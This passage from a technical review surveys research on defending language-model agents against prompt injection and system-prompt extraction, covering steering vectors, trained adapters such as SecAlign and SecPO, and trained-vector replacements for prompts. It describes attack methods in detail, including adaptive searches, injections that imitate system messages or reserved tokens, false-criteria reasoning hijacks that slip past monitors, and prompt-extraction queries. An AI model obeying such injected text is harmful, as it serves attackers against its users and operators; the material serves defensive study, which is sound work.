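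Task completion scores can also miss damage to what the model writes. Steering reduced the fidelity of web page summaries by about 7 to 9 points more than other defences that alter the context, and a manual check confirmed that some facts were missing. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 points when the questions were inside steered text. A review summariser would have to accept or test for this kind of loss, because nearly everything it reads is steered. The vector's meaning explains only part of the damage, since two random vectors of the same size reduced task completion on AgentDojo even more.

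### Adaptive attacks on the steered model

Russinovich also tested attackers who knew about the defence. One program, AutoDojo, repeatedly rewrote its injections based on how the steered agent responded. After six rounds it succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, compared with 67.3% and 73.0% without steering. On gpt-oss-20b, rewriting raised the success rate by only 2.8 percentage points over the initial attacks. Longer runs might succeed more often, and nobody has run this kind of attack on the steered versions of Gemma-4 or GLM-4.5-Air.

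In another test, an attacker who had the exact vector and its strength ran GCG through the steered model and succeeded in 2 of 52 episodes. Russinovich also replayed 2,018 texts that had succeeded in a public hacking contest. None worked on the steered gpt-oss-20b, though the texts had been written for other systems.

An attacker might get around the defence by exploiting the rescaling step with text that produces long activations, because a subtraction of fixed size turns a long activation less than a short one. In simulations, activations 25% longer were enough to bring back some attacks, but the best text Russinovich could find lengthened them by about 1%. A more obvious approach, writing commands whose activations have little component along the vector, is untested.

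The defence was weakest against parameter manipulation, in which the agent makes the call it was supposed to make but with a value chosen by the attacker. For example, the shop's agent has to order a replacement lid, reads a "corrected" part number in a review, and orders the wrong lid. The attacker tried 24 wordings in each of 18 test cases. Without steering, all 18 cases had at least one wording that worked, and with steering, 13 did. Steering reduced the success rate per attempt from 70.8% to 30.3%. The most successful wordings were bland corrections, whereas Russinovich had built the vector from commands that claimed authority.

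The timing of the decision may matter more than the wording. Classifiers applied to the injected text did little better than chance at predicting whether the model would adopt the attacker's value, but they predicted it well when applied as the model wrote out the value. Typically, the model had first quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then acted on the quotation. Steering is applied to tool output but not to the model's reasoning, so the vector did not act on the quoted instruction. Steering the reasoning as well barely helped, and 11 of 18 cases still failed.

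### Keeping an agent on task

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about steering. They built agents with narrow jobs, such as booking medical appointments, and measured how often each agent accepted suitable requests and refused unsuitable ones. They disguised some of the unsuitable requests, for example by turning a question about fractions into a request to classify a customer's transaction for a compliance audit. Llama-3.3-70B refused 70% of the undisguised requests but only 4% of the disguised ones.

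Lei and colleagues wrote an inverted system prompt for each of two agents, a bank assistant and an appointment scheduler, that told the agent to refuse the requests it was meant to handle and accept all others. They subtracted activations under the inverted prompt from those under the real one, summed the differences over 15 questions, and used the sum to steer three models.

They write that steering brings little benefit, but their results are more mixed. The overall score, which combines acceptance and refusal on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 2.6 to 17.1 points. The steered bank assistant on Qwen3-4B refused 45% of disguised requests, up from 24%. On Ministral-8B, it refused only 6%, up from none, and the steered scheduler accepted 65% of legitimate requests, down from 77%. These results are for the best layer and steering factor in each case, and judging by the percentages, each refusal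 test used only about 60 requests.

Adding text usually worked better than steering. One method followed the user's request with a sentence telling the model to go back to its system prompt. This raised the overall score of Phi-4, a 15-billion-parameter model, by about 15 points across all the agents, while steering the same model gained 2.6 and 3.8 points on the two agents tested. The advantage might not hold when users attack the system prompt itself, since prompts placed last did worst when users told Gemma to disregard its instructions.

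### What one direction can express

A fixed vector suits a ban on telephone numbers because it pushes in the same direction whatever the input. The ban doesn't require a model to decide whether each request belongs to its job, as appointment scheduling does.

Suppose the shop wants the model to give the price only if the customer asks, and the model gives the price when an internal number is positive. If this number is 1 whether or not the customer has asked, a vector that subtracts 2 makes it −1 in both cases, and the model never gives the price. If the number is 3 when the customer has asked and 1 otherwise, the same vector makes it 1 and −1, and the model follows the rule. In this simplified picture, a vector can enforce the rule only by moving a threshold on a distinction the model already makes. But later layers aren't linear, so a vector might also switch on a conditional habit learned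 in training, much as a one-vector prefix selected among tasks in Petrov and colleagues' experiments.

A rule about which instructions take priority is conditional in the same way. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, tried to make Llama-3.1-8B favour its system prompt over the user. The vector came from prompts in which a majority opinion conflicted with a minority one, because the model followed the majority much more reliably than it followed its system prompt. In one test, the system prompt set a limit of five words and the user asked for at least 30. Strong steering shortened the answer, as intended. It also shortened the answer when the two instructions were swapped, which meant obeying the user. Zeng reads this as a general increase in instruction-following, regardless of who gave the instruction. But the test used a single question, so the vector may simply shorten answers. A random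 vector also shortened the answer in the first case.

Steering vectors also lose details. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) describes vectors for simple instructions, mostly about format. With no written instruction, steering raised the share of compliant answers from about 10% to about 30%. It worked less well when each case required its own specific sentence, probably because averaging over examples had removed the wording. A full system prompt has many such details, and exceptions that apply only to some requests. Adding a separate vector for each clause doesn't solve this, because the vectors can interfere. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.3, subtracting 5 units of one also removes 1.5 units of the other.

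A written prompt is more flexible because its effect varies from token to token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as steering with a different factor at each position, and proposes computing those factors from the activations. This could make steering more precise, but hostile text could then influence the factor, as it can with Penman's overlays. CounterSteer avoids that problem because the software uses each token's source to decide whether to steer it. This works for rules about where text came from, but the software can't tell from a message's source whether the customer has asked for the price.

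## Adapters trained for one task or against injected instructions

An adapter can hold a more detailed instruction than a single steering vector, and its effect varies with the input. Some researchers use adapters or similar fine-tuning to train a model for one task, so that the kettle shop's model summarises reviews without a written instruction. Others train a general model to ignore commands in data, in which case the shop still writes its instruction in words, as it would with DefensiveTokens.

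### Training the task into a model

In *Jatmo*, Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) removed the instruction from the input. They argue that prompt injection works because instructions and data share a channel and instruction tuning has taught the model to follow instructions wherever they appear. An application usually runs a general model M on a fixed prompt P joined to some data D. Jatmo replaces M(P + D) with F(D), where F is a model that performs only the task described in P.

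To build F, the operator collects inputs D<sub>i</sub> that contain no attacks, such as sets of reviews. An instruction-tuned model, the teacher, generates an answer R<sub>i</sub> = M(P + D<sub>i</sub>) to each. The operator then trains a base model, which has had no instruction tuning, to produce R<sub>i</sub> from D<sub>i</sub> alone. The teacher is vulnerable to injection, but this doesn't matter because it only processes clean inputs. An operator without suitable data can use a language model to generate it. With 400 real examples, the trained models reached 98% of the teacher's quality, and with one real example and 800 generated ones they reached 96%.

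Piet and colleagues tested Jatmo on seven tasks, including summarising Amazon reviews, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher and davinci-002 as the base model, both from OpenAI. They took ten attacks from a public hacking contest and wrote three more for each task, all meant to make the model print a single word. The best attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. Only two of 23,400 attacked inputs worked against Jatmo. The successful injection was in review summarisation and was much longer than the reviews around it.

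These attacks were fixed in advance, and the scoring favoured the defence. An attack counted as a success only if the output contained nothing but the attacker's word, so a normal summary with the word added at the end counted as a failure. However, Piet and colleagues checked 3,900 news summaries by hand and found only four such partial successes.

### A retest with LoRA

Two years later, Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated the procedure with LoRA adapters on three small base models. They grouped reviews of beauty products in threes, had GPT-3.5 summarise each group, and trained the adapters on the resulting 1,500 pairs. For comparison, they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same data through OpenAI's service.

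They generated the attacks with a modified version of HOUYI, a framework that combines and varies pieces of injected text. They ran 72 prompts that told the model to add a word to the end of its summary and 72 that told it to reveal the date. The overlap column is ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a summary matches the wording of a reference summary. The other figures are attack success rates (ASRs) in percent.

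| Model | Overlap | Added word | Date | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, base | 0.29 | 13.8 | 5.6 | 9.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.33 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| Qwen1.5 4B, base | 0.43 | 26.4 | 23.6 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, instruction-tuned | 0.88 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

All four models had learned the same task from the same examples, yet every attack succeeded against GPT-3.5, the only instruction-tuned one. This suggests that Jatmo's protection comes from the lack of instruction tuning, not from the adapter. Piet and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that an instruction-tuned model can already carry out many other tasks. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3.5 is also much larger and OpenAI's service may train it differently. Training the same adapter on the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model would be a cleaner test.

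Suri and McCrae found that the base models also sometimes obeyed simple imperatives, and that words associated with programming could make them abandon the summary and write code. They attribute this to the web pages used in pretraining, which include many tutorials and programming questions, so even a base model has seen instructions followed by results. Attacks in mixed languages also succeeded.

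Four models are too few to support Suri and McCrae's further conclusion that models that write better summaries are easier to hijack. GPT-3.5 accounts for most of the pattern, and it also wrote the reference summaries, so its overlap score of 0.88 partly measures similarity to its own output. The three base models rank in the same order by overlap and by ASR, but this would happen by chance one time in six, and the two lowest ASRs differ by only two attacks out of 144. The original Jatmo models also resisted nearly every attack while staying within 2% of their teacher's quality, though they faced weaker attacks.

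Instruction tuning matters for products that ship a separate adapter for each task, as Apple's on-device models do. If the shared model has been instruction-tuned, it may still follow injected instructions when running with an adapter trained for summaries. Only tests on the product can show how vulnerable it is, since the manufacturer may have added other defences.

### Training a general model to ignore commands

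Jatmo needs a new model for every prompt, so it is no use for a chatbot, where each prompt may occur only once. StruQ and SecAlign instead train one general model to treat data differently from instructions. Sizhe Chen, first author of the DefensiveTokens paper, also led the work on both defences and on their successors, Meta-SecAlign and SecPO.

*StruQ*, by Chen, Piet and colleagues, introduced structured queries, which keep the prompt and the data in separate parts of the input. Special tokens mark the parts, and the software removes these tokens from the data so an attacker can't insert them. The model is trained on examples with commands planted in the data. Training uses the same loss as DefensiveTokens but updates the model's weights or an adapter. This loss makes the right answer more probable but doesn't directly penalise the answer the attacker wants.

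*SecAlign* (2024) adds that penalty through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training a model to prefer one answer to another. For an attacked input x, let y⁺ be the right answer to the operator's instruction and y⁻ the answer to the injected command, and let p₀ be the frozen model from which training started. The loss is

L = −log σ(β log [p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)])

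The fractions measure how far training has moved each answer's probability from its starting value. Suppose y⁺ is a fair summary of the kettle reviews and y⁻ is a false report of a recall. The original model gives them log-probabilities of −60 and −20, so it is far more likely to produce the false report. Before training, both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training moves the log-probabilities to −40 and −50, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 and the loss falls to 0.007.

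*SecAlign* calls its setting simplified, because real applications may not separate instructions from data so clearly. It also advises against using the method as the only defence.

### What the adapter learned by mistake

The SecAlign paper reported almost no loss of usefulness, but *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found a large loss when it applied the method to Llama 3.3 70B and tested the model as an agent. The undefended model completed 59.8% of the tasks in AgentDojo, while the SecAlign version completed 6.2%.

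They traced part of the problem to the position of the attacks in the training data. SecAlign always put the injected command at the end, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the user's request often comes after instructions in the system prompt. When a user asked an agent trained this way to read a file and adjust a rent payment, the agent returned an empty answer.

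Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injected commands at the start of the data. It also trains on the undefended model's own answers, as DefensiveTokens do, instead of answers from an older OpenAI model. The table gives results in percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Injected commands in training | Source of training answers | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo ASR | SEP ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | – | 59.8 | 14.7 | 99.7 |
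| End only | Same model | 15.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Start or end | text-davinci-003 | 15.5 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Start or end | GPT-5 | 57.7 | 7.7 | 36.2 |
| Start or end | Same model | 84.5 | 1.9 | 4.0 |

Both changes were necessary. As with the ASIDE agent, an attack success rate of 0% means little when the agent completes only 15.5% of its tasks. Training on answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model, gave worse security than training on the model's own answers. Chen and colleagues think that training on unfamiliar answers largely teaches the model to imitate another model's style.

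The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% is odd, because training against injection shouldn't make an agent better at its work. In the logs, the adapted model failed to make a tool call or got stuck repeating one less often, but Chen and colleagues don't know why. The other models they tested showed no such gain. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

Meta-SecAlign is a LoRA adapter, so an operator can change its strength after training. Lowering the scaling factor α from its trained value of 8 moves the weights back towards the undefended model, and setting it to zero removes the defence. Raising α lowered the average attack success rate across six benchmarks of fixed attacks, with a small loss of usefulness.

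### Adaptive attacks

The low ASRs above come from fixed attacks, and trained defences have done much worse when the attacker adapts. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) retested the published StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama 3 8B. They objected that earlier tests had relied mostly on one injected command to print a fixed phrase. They instead injected various tasks, such as detecting spam or answering exam questions, and scored the model's performance on the attacker's task from 0 to 1.

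Ordinary GCG scored 0.24 against SecAlign on one benchmark and 0.72 on the other. In the comparison with DefensiveTokens, GCG succeeded against SecAlign on the same Llama model only 1.9% of the time. The two comparisons scored attacks differently, but the gap suggests that SecAlign learned to resist the usual test command much better than other commands.

Jia and colleagues then adapted the attack to the delimiters. The software strips the special tokens from the data, so they replaced them with the ordinary tokens that have the closest embeddings. GCG then scored 0.46 and 0.88 on the two benchmarks against SecAlign, and 1.00 on both against StruQ. The exact figures are uncertain because the GCG tests covered only 50 and 25 cases, but the results show that an attacker can still imitate reserved tokens after they are removed from the data.

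The defences also made the models less useful. Earlier tests compared each defended model with an older OpenAI model, a comparison that can hide a decline. When Jia and colleagues compared them directly with the undefended Llama, StruQ's answers won 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%, where equal quality would give about 50%. Accuracy on exam questions fell from 0.45 to 0.35 with StruQ and 0.34 with SecAlign.

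Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ and Meta-SecAlign without using the weights. Against StruQ, they trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write injections, and it succeeded in every case they tried. Against Meta-SecAlign, they used a search in which a language model repeatedly varied the most promising attacks. This search succeeded 96% of the time on AgentDojo, where fixed attacks had succeeded 2% of the time. Many of the successful injections imitated messages from the system. Because the attacks arrived as text, exclusive write access to the adapter did not stop them.

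Nasr and colleagues compare the failure to that of early defences for image classifiers. Training those classifiers on a fixed set of weak attacks didn't protect them from new ones. The only training that helped used strong attacks, found by searching against the current version of the model as it trained. The current version of *Meta-SecAlign*, from September 2026, states that the method remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

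### Training against stronger attacks

Chen, Peng and colleagues applied that lesson in *SecPO* (October 2026). For each training example, a language model proposes eight versions of the injected command, the model being trained responds to all of them, and another language model scores how far each response obeys the command. The best version is the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trains on the strongest attack found. This took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs for Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues then reused the finished attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B without a second search.

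They also changed the loss. DPO measures progress from the original model's behaviour on the attacked input, which is exactly the behaviour the defence is meant to remove. SecPO measures it from the original model's behaviour on the same input without the attack:

L = −log σ(β log [p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x<sub>clean</sub>)] − β log [p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x<sub>clean</sub>)])

In the kettle example, suppose that without the competitor's command, the original model gives the fair summary a log-probability of −20 and the false recall −120. Training has so far moved the two values on the attacked input to −40 and −50. The expression inside σ is now 0.1 × (−20) − 0.1 × 70 = −9, and the loss is about 9. DPO gave a loss of 0.007 at the same point and would almost have stopped adjusting the weights for this example. SecPO keeps adjusting them until the model prefers the fair summary about as strongly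 as it would have without the attack.

For any one example, the DPO and SecPO losses move the weights in the same direction but by different amounts. SecPO moves them most on examples where the injected command had the most influence on the original model. In training runs on Llama without the stronger attacks, the log-probability of hijacked answers fell to about −400 with DPO and −700 with SecPO.

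The next table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in percent on the SEP benchmark. In the two searches, the attacker had up to 800 attempts at each case, and the case counted as a success if any attempt worked. The trained attacker had ten attempts at each case.

| Model and attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | Stronger attacks, DPO | Stronger attacks, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, genetic search | 100.0 | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
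| Llama 3.1 8B, tree search | 100.0 | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained attacker | 98.7 | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 100.0 | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, tree search | 100.0 | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained attacker | 98.1 | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

None of these three methods produced the training attacks, so the defence carries over to other kinds of search. An attack counted only if nine verdicts from language models all agreed that it had worked. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 outputs by hand and found no errors, though this rule might seem to favour the defence. On Llama, the adapter has the same rank and modifies the same matrices as Meta-SecAlign's, so the improvement comes from the training and not from a larger channel.

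The protection also extended to agents, although the training data contained no agent examples. On 80 AgentDojo cases, the genetic search succeeded 8.8% of the time against SecPO's Qwen model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign's. All the AgentDojo runs also repeated the user's request in the prompt, so the adapter was not the only defense. On DTaP-Bench, a larger set of fixed but strong attacks, the rates were 7.6% and 45.9%. SecPO's model did about as well as the undefended one on nine tests of usefulness.

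Of the defences in this family, SecPO has by far the best results under adaptive attack, but the results come from the group that built it. The group also assumed that the attacker doesn't have the weights, which anyone can download if an operator uses the published model, though Chen and colleagues do report better resistance to GCG than before. In the main experiments, the models answered without reasoning first. When the group used the stronger attacks to train a reasoning version of Qwen by another method, the ASR on DTaP-Bench fell from 48.4% to 15.5%, which is still about twice the rate for the version without reasoning.

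Attacks have become more expensive but are still affordable. A successful attack on the SecPO agent cost $34.90 on average. Most of the attacks that still worked presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's own. In one case, the agent read in a project's README file that it had to write and run extra code for the tests to pass. It did so and also made the repair the user had asked for. The agent also completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench, so a user who checked only the result might not notice the attack.

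### Ignoring the command and losing the text

A model can resist an injected command by treating it as ordinary text or by leaving it out. Attack success rates don't distinguish the two. Leaving it out may be fine in a summary of kettle reviews, but a shop translating the reviews needs every sentence, including those that read like commands.

In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate these outcomes. In one example, the task is to list every university in a passage that contains a question about which state Stanford University is in. The model can obey the question and answer "California", treat it as text and add Stanford to the list, or ignore it and leave Stanford out. Security is the share of cases in which the model doesn't obey, and fidelity is the share in which it doesn't ignore the text.

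Without defenses, Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.8% for security and 96.5% for fidelity. SecAlign training raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama also reached 99.3% security, with 73.9% fidelity. None of the 48 configurations in the study scored high on both measures.

The fall in fidelity makes the adapter look worse than it is. On the smaller Llama, the share of cases in which the model correctly handled the text as data rose from 50.2% to 67.0%, because it now handled the text correctly in many cases where it used to obey it. Of all the cases where the model used to obey, SecAlign turned 54.0% into correct handling and 36.6% into omissions, while DefensiveTokens turned 26.8% into correct handling and 60.3% into omissions.

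In a further test with agents that call tools, the SecAlign version of the 70B model had a fidelity of only 31.7%. Hermon and colleagues take this as evidence that SecAlign achieves security by filtering. However, the undefended model scored only 44.0% on the same test, so the adapter accounts for about 12 points of the shortfall.

More training can teach a model to process much of the text it would otherwise ignore. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller SecAlign model to prefer handling a command as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. The training used counting, extraction and translation tasks, and the test used editing, which was new to the model. It handled the text correctly in 80.6% of cases, up from 43.2%, and still obeyed the commands less than 1% of the time. The benchmark's commands are fixed, so the test doesn't show whether the retrained model is more vulnerable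 to attacks adapted to it.

How cautious a model should be depends on what each mistake costs. If a suspicious sentence is an attack with probability q, Hermon and colleagues calculate that dropping it is the better choice when

q > C<sub>drop</sub> / (C<sub>drop</sub> + C<sub>hijack</sub>)

where C<sub>drop</sub> is the cost of losing a legitimate sentence and C<sub>hijack</sub> is the cost of a successful attack. Suppose q is 10%. If an attack costs four times as much as a lost sentence, the threshold is 1/5 and the model should keep the sentence. If an attack costs 19 times as much, as it might for an agent that can spend money, the threshold is 1/20 and the model should drop it. Meta-SecAlign's adjustable strength could help an operator choose between these settings.

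### Changing how the model decides

All these defences aim to keep the model on the operator's task. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, instead attacked the way a model carries out that task. Their injected text supplies false criteria for reaching an answer, without overriding the operator's instruction or demanding a particular answer. For example, an email might state that only messages with active links now count as spam. A spam filter that accepts this will still be doing its assigned task, but it will pass a fraudulent message that has no links.

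A language model builds such attacks automatically by listing common reasons for giving an input its correct label, then picking reasons that don't apply to that input. The injected text presents these as the rules and works through them to the wrong conclusion. Liu and colleagues tested the attack on toxic comments, negative reviews and spam. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions that each attack overturned. The combined attack is a command to drop the task and do something else, while the topic attack leads up to its command gradually through a fake conversation.

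| Defence and attack | Toxic comments | Negative reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, combined attack | 18.1 | 11.0 | 16.5 |
| StruQ, topic attack | 12.3 | 7.2 | 39.6 |
| StruQ, false criteria | 47.3 | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| SecAlign, combined attack | 2.1 | 0.8 | 12.2 |
| SecAlign, topic attack | 15.4 | 3.4 | 84.8 |
| SecAlign, false criteria | 15.2 | 22.8 | 55.3 |

StruQ resists injected commands far better than it resists false criteria. The pattern is less consistent for SecAlign, against which the topic attack succeeded more often than false criteria on spam and equally often on toxic comments. SecAlign also held the success rate of false criteria to 15.2% on toxic comments, so training against injected commands seems to give some protection against false criteria.

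Liu and colleagues checked that the model kept doing its task under attack. They added requirements to the spam filter's system prompt, such as writing the answer in a particular data format. An undefended Gemma-3-27B met the format requirement 98% of the time when the email contained false criteria, but no more than 49% of the time under attacks that replaced the task. A monitor that looks for signs that a model has abandoned its instructions would therefore find very few during a false-criteria attack.

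Much of the attack's effect came from the fabricated reasoning. On Gemma, false criteria overturned 96.1% of correct spam decisions when the text also applied them step by step, and 45.5% when it only stated them. An attacker doesn't need the operator's data to find suitable criteria, since criteria drawn from invented emails worked just as well as those from real ones.

False criteria are arguably a kind of instruction, and a defence could train on them as SecPO trains on stronger commands. SecPO resists attacks close to the user's own task better than its predecessor, Meta-SecAlign. In 481 such cases, the attack success rate was 12.3% for SecPO and 55.1% for Meta-SecAlign. One of these attacks requested a plausible but wrong medical diagnosis, but it still contained a command. Chen and colleagues regard misleading information without any command as an open problem, for example when a false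 bug report leads an agent to install a harmful package.

Protecting the instruction doesn't solve this problem, whichever channel carries the instruction. The kettle shop could train its own criteria into an adapter, such as requiring several reviews to support a claim about safety. That would make it harder for the competitor to supply different criteria. But the model would still have to judge from the reviews whether a claim has that support, and the competitor could fake it by writing several reviews.

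## Replacing the system prompt with vectors to keep it secret

The kettle shop may also want to keep its review summariser's prompt private. It may have spent months refining the prompt, and a rival could copy it by asking the summariser for the text. A model can repeat anything in its context, and it needs this ability for ordinary tasks such as quoting a review. Several research groups therefore replace the system prompt with trained vectors, so that the context contains no prompt text for the model to repeat.

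### How often text prompts leak

The usual precaution is to tell the model to keep its prompt secret. This is inadequate, as Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito concluded in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) after extracting hidden system messages from Claude and Bing Chat. They also found that blocking any answer that contains part of the prompt does not stop extraction in general. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) assesses defensive instructions more favorably, but it covers only hand-written attacks.

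Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, measured how often applications leaked their system prompts on six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. They sent publicly known extraction queries to 200 applications on each platform, repeating each query ten times. They counted a leak if the developer confirmed it, or if at least seven of the ten responses agreed and two researchers accepted the result. By this measure, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their prompts, with a rate of at least 81% on every platform. The true figure may be somewhat lower, since a model could generate much the same false prompt each time.

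About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions against revealing the prompt, so such instructions often fail. But Yang and colleagues do not report how common these instructions were among the 136 applications that did not leak, so we can't tell whether they help at all. In 1.6% of cases the leaked prompt contained credentials such as an API key, which outsiders could use at the developer's expense.

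Software can also try to catch extraction queries before they reach the model, as the detector AdvGuard does in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026). But many of these queries look like innocent requests, and a detector built for prompt injection caught only 38.3% of the queries that Yang and colleagues tried.

### Prompt obfuscation

Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, replace the system prompt with a soft prompt that has the same effect on the model's answers. They start from random vectors and adjust them by gradient descent to reduce

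L(t) = Σ<sub>u</sub> [CE(M(s, u), M(t, u)) + KL(M(s, u) ‖ M(t, u))]

where s is the original prompt, t is the soft prompt, u is a user's message and M gives the model's output. The cross-entropy, CE, is low when the soft prompt makes the original answer probable. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose that under the shop's written prompt, the next word is "leaks" with probability 0.8 and "drips" with probability 0.2, and the answer uses "leaks". If the soft prompt gives each word 0.5, the cross-entropy is 0.69 and the divergence is 0.19. Both terms push the vectors towards the original probabilities.

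The training data for each prompt was 640 questions or texts to summarise, taken from public datasets. No one had to write correct answers, because the targets were the model's own outputs under the original prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the soft prompt's outputs resembled the original prompt's outputs about as closely as outputs from a second run of the original prompt did.

Pape and colleagues tested secrecy against an attacker who could only send queries, using 105 queries that Zhang and colleagues had designed. When the system prompt was text asking for a pirate accent, an average of 27 of these queries recovered at least 90% of it. None did so when the system prompt was a soft prompt.

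Pape and colleagues also considered an attacker who has the model's weights and the vectors. Replacing each vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary mostly recovered the random tokens that training had started from. Searching for readable text with the same effect as the vectors worked better, recovering fragments such as "pirate accent". They regard this as a limited leak, but their prompts were only about ten tokens long, and those two words convey most of the style instruction. Anyone who saw the model's answers could have guessed those words without the vectors.

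An attacker who has the weights and the vectors may not need to read the prompt. A soft prompt works only with the model it was trained for, but the attacker could run it unchanged on that model.

### ProxyPrompt

Pape and colleagues' loss has no term for secrecy, so nothing in it penalises vectors that lead the model to describe its instructions. Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026), in *ProxyPrompt*, added one:

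L(t) = (1/N) Σ<sub>u</sub> CE(M(s, u), M(t, u)) + CE(M([t; s′], u′), d)

The first part again matches the model's answers under the original prompt, over N ordinary queries. In the second part, u′ is a plain request for the instructions, s′ is an added sentence telling the model to repeat them when asked, and d is a decoy, which was "Stop stealing the prompts!" in most of the experiments. Training makes the model likely to answer the request with the decoy. The operator can't know what real attackers will type, so u′ stands in for all their requests. Adding s′ makes sure that the model tries to comply, and the operator removes it after training.

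Zhuang and colleagues applied their method to 88 prompts on each of three models, using 100 queries per prompt, 20 of them for validation. They attacked each of the 264 combinations with 193 extraction queries and counted a leak if any sentence of the original prompt had an equivalent in the most promising response. By this strict test, 14 combinations leaked, so the method protected 94.7%. A filter on the output protected 42.8%, and training without the decoy term, which is close to Pape and colleagues' method, protected 81.1%.

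All 14 leaks came from classification tasks and revealed only the general aim, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Performance on the intended task stayed between 93% and 101% of the original.

The attacker in these tests had no access to the weights. Zhuang and colleagues also looked up the nearest token to each vector, as an attacker with the weights could, and found unrelated fragments in several languages. They did not try the kind of search that recovered "pirate accent", so it is unknown how well ProxyPrompt would resist it.

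### SysVec

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Steal Nothing*, moved the instruction deeper into the model. Their method, SysVec, trains one steering vector for each system prompt and adds it to the activations at a middle layer. For a user's question x, let y⁺ be the answer the model gives with the written prompt and y⁻ the answer it gives without one. The loss is

L = −log σ(β log [p<sub>v</sub>(y⁺ | x) / p(y⁺ | x)] − β log [p<sub>v</sub>(y⁻ | x) / p(y⁻ | x)])

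where p<sub>v</sub> is the probability of an answer with the vector added and p is the probability without it. This is the same form as SecAlign's loss. If the shop's prompt asks for brevity, y⁺ might be a two-sentence summary and y⁻ a full page. The vector has to make the short summary more likely and the long one less likely.

Cao and colleagues took five system prompts that had leaked from real ChatGPT applications, such as a Dungeons & Dragons game master and a statistics tutor. GPT-4o wrote 1,000 questions for each prompt, 800 of them for training. A language model scored how much of the prompt each attack revealed, from 1 to 10. On Llama 3 8B, the average over ten attacks was 5.68 with the written prompt and 2.94 with SysVec. Answer quality, scored on a similar scale, was almost the same, at 7.35 with the written prompt and 7.32 with SysVec. It was lower with a LoRA adapter (5.84) and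 a soft prompt (6.41), but Cao and colleagues trained both with an ordinary loss, so the difference may not be due to the channel.

A leakage score of nearly 3 suggests that some information still leaks. When Cao and colleagues rephrased an attack and repeated it, the responses differed in wording but were similar in meaning. Attackers could apparently still get a description of what the model was doing, even though it could not reproduce its prompt word for word.

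GCG run with the model's weights revealed little more, with scores between 1.6 and 2.2. A more successful attack required a copy of the model, knowledge of the layer where SysVec acts and access to the application's output probabilities. With 5,000 queries, the attacker trained a new vector to reproduce those probabilities. On the one prompt tested, the copy scored 6.89 for quality, compared with 7.80 for the original vector. Converting the copy into text produced prompts that scored only 3.35, but a rival who only wants a working imitation wouldn't need the text.

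### What the vectors leave out

Yang and colleagues compared these approaches on their own benchmark, LeakBench. It has 50 system prompts like those in real applications, with about 100 ordinary queries for each, and 200 extraction queries for each of three models. The extraction queries include hand-written attacks and some found by gradient search. The table shows a language model's scores from 1 to 10 for leakage (lower is better) and quality (higher is better). *PromptKeeper* checks each response for signs of a leak and regenerates the response if it finds any. AREA is Yang and colleagues' own defence.

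| Defence | Llama 2 7B, leakage | Llama 2 7B, quality | Llama 3.1 8B, leakage | Llama 3.1 8B, quality | Mistral 7B, leakage | Mistral 7B, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction not to reveal | 4.73 | 7.29 | 6.14 | 7.64 | 5.76 | 6.64 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 | 3.99 | 5.85 | 5.57 | 2.53 | 4.45 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1.14 | 4.34 | 1.12 | 5.34 | – | – |
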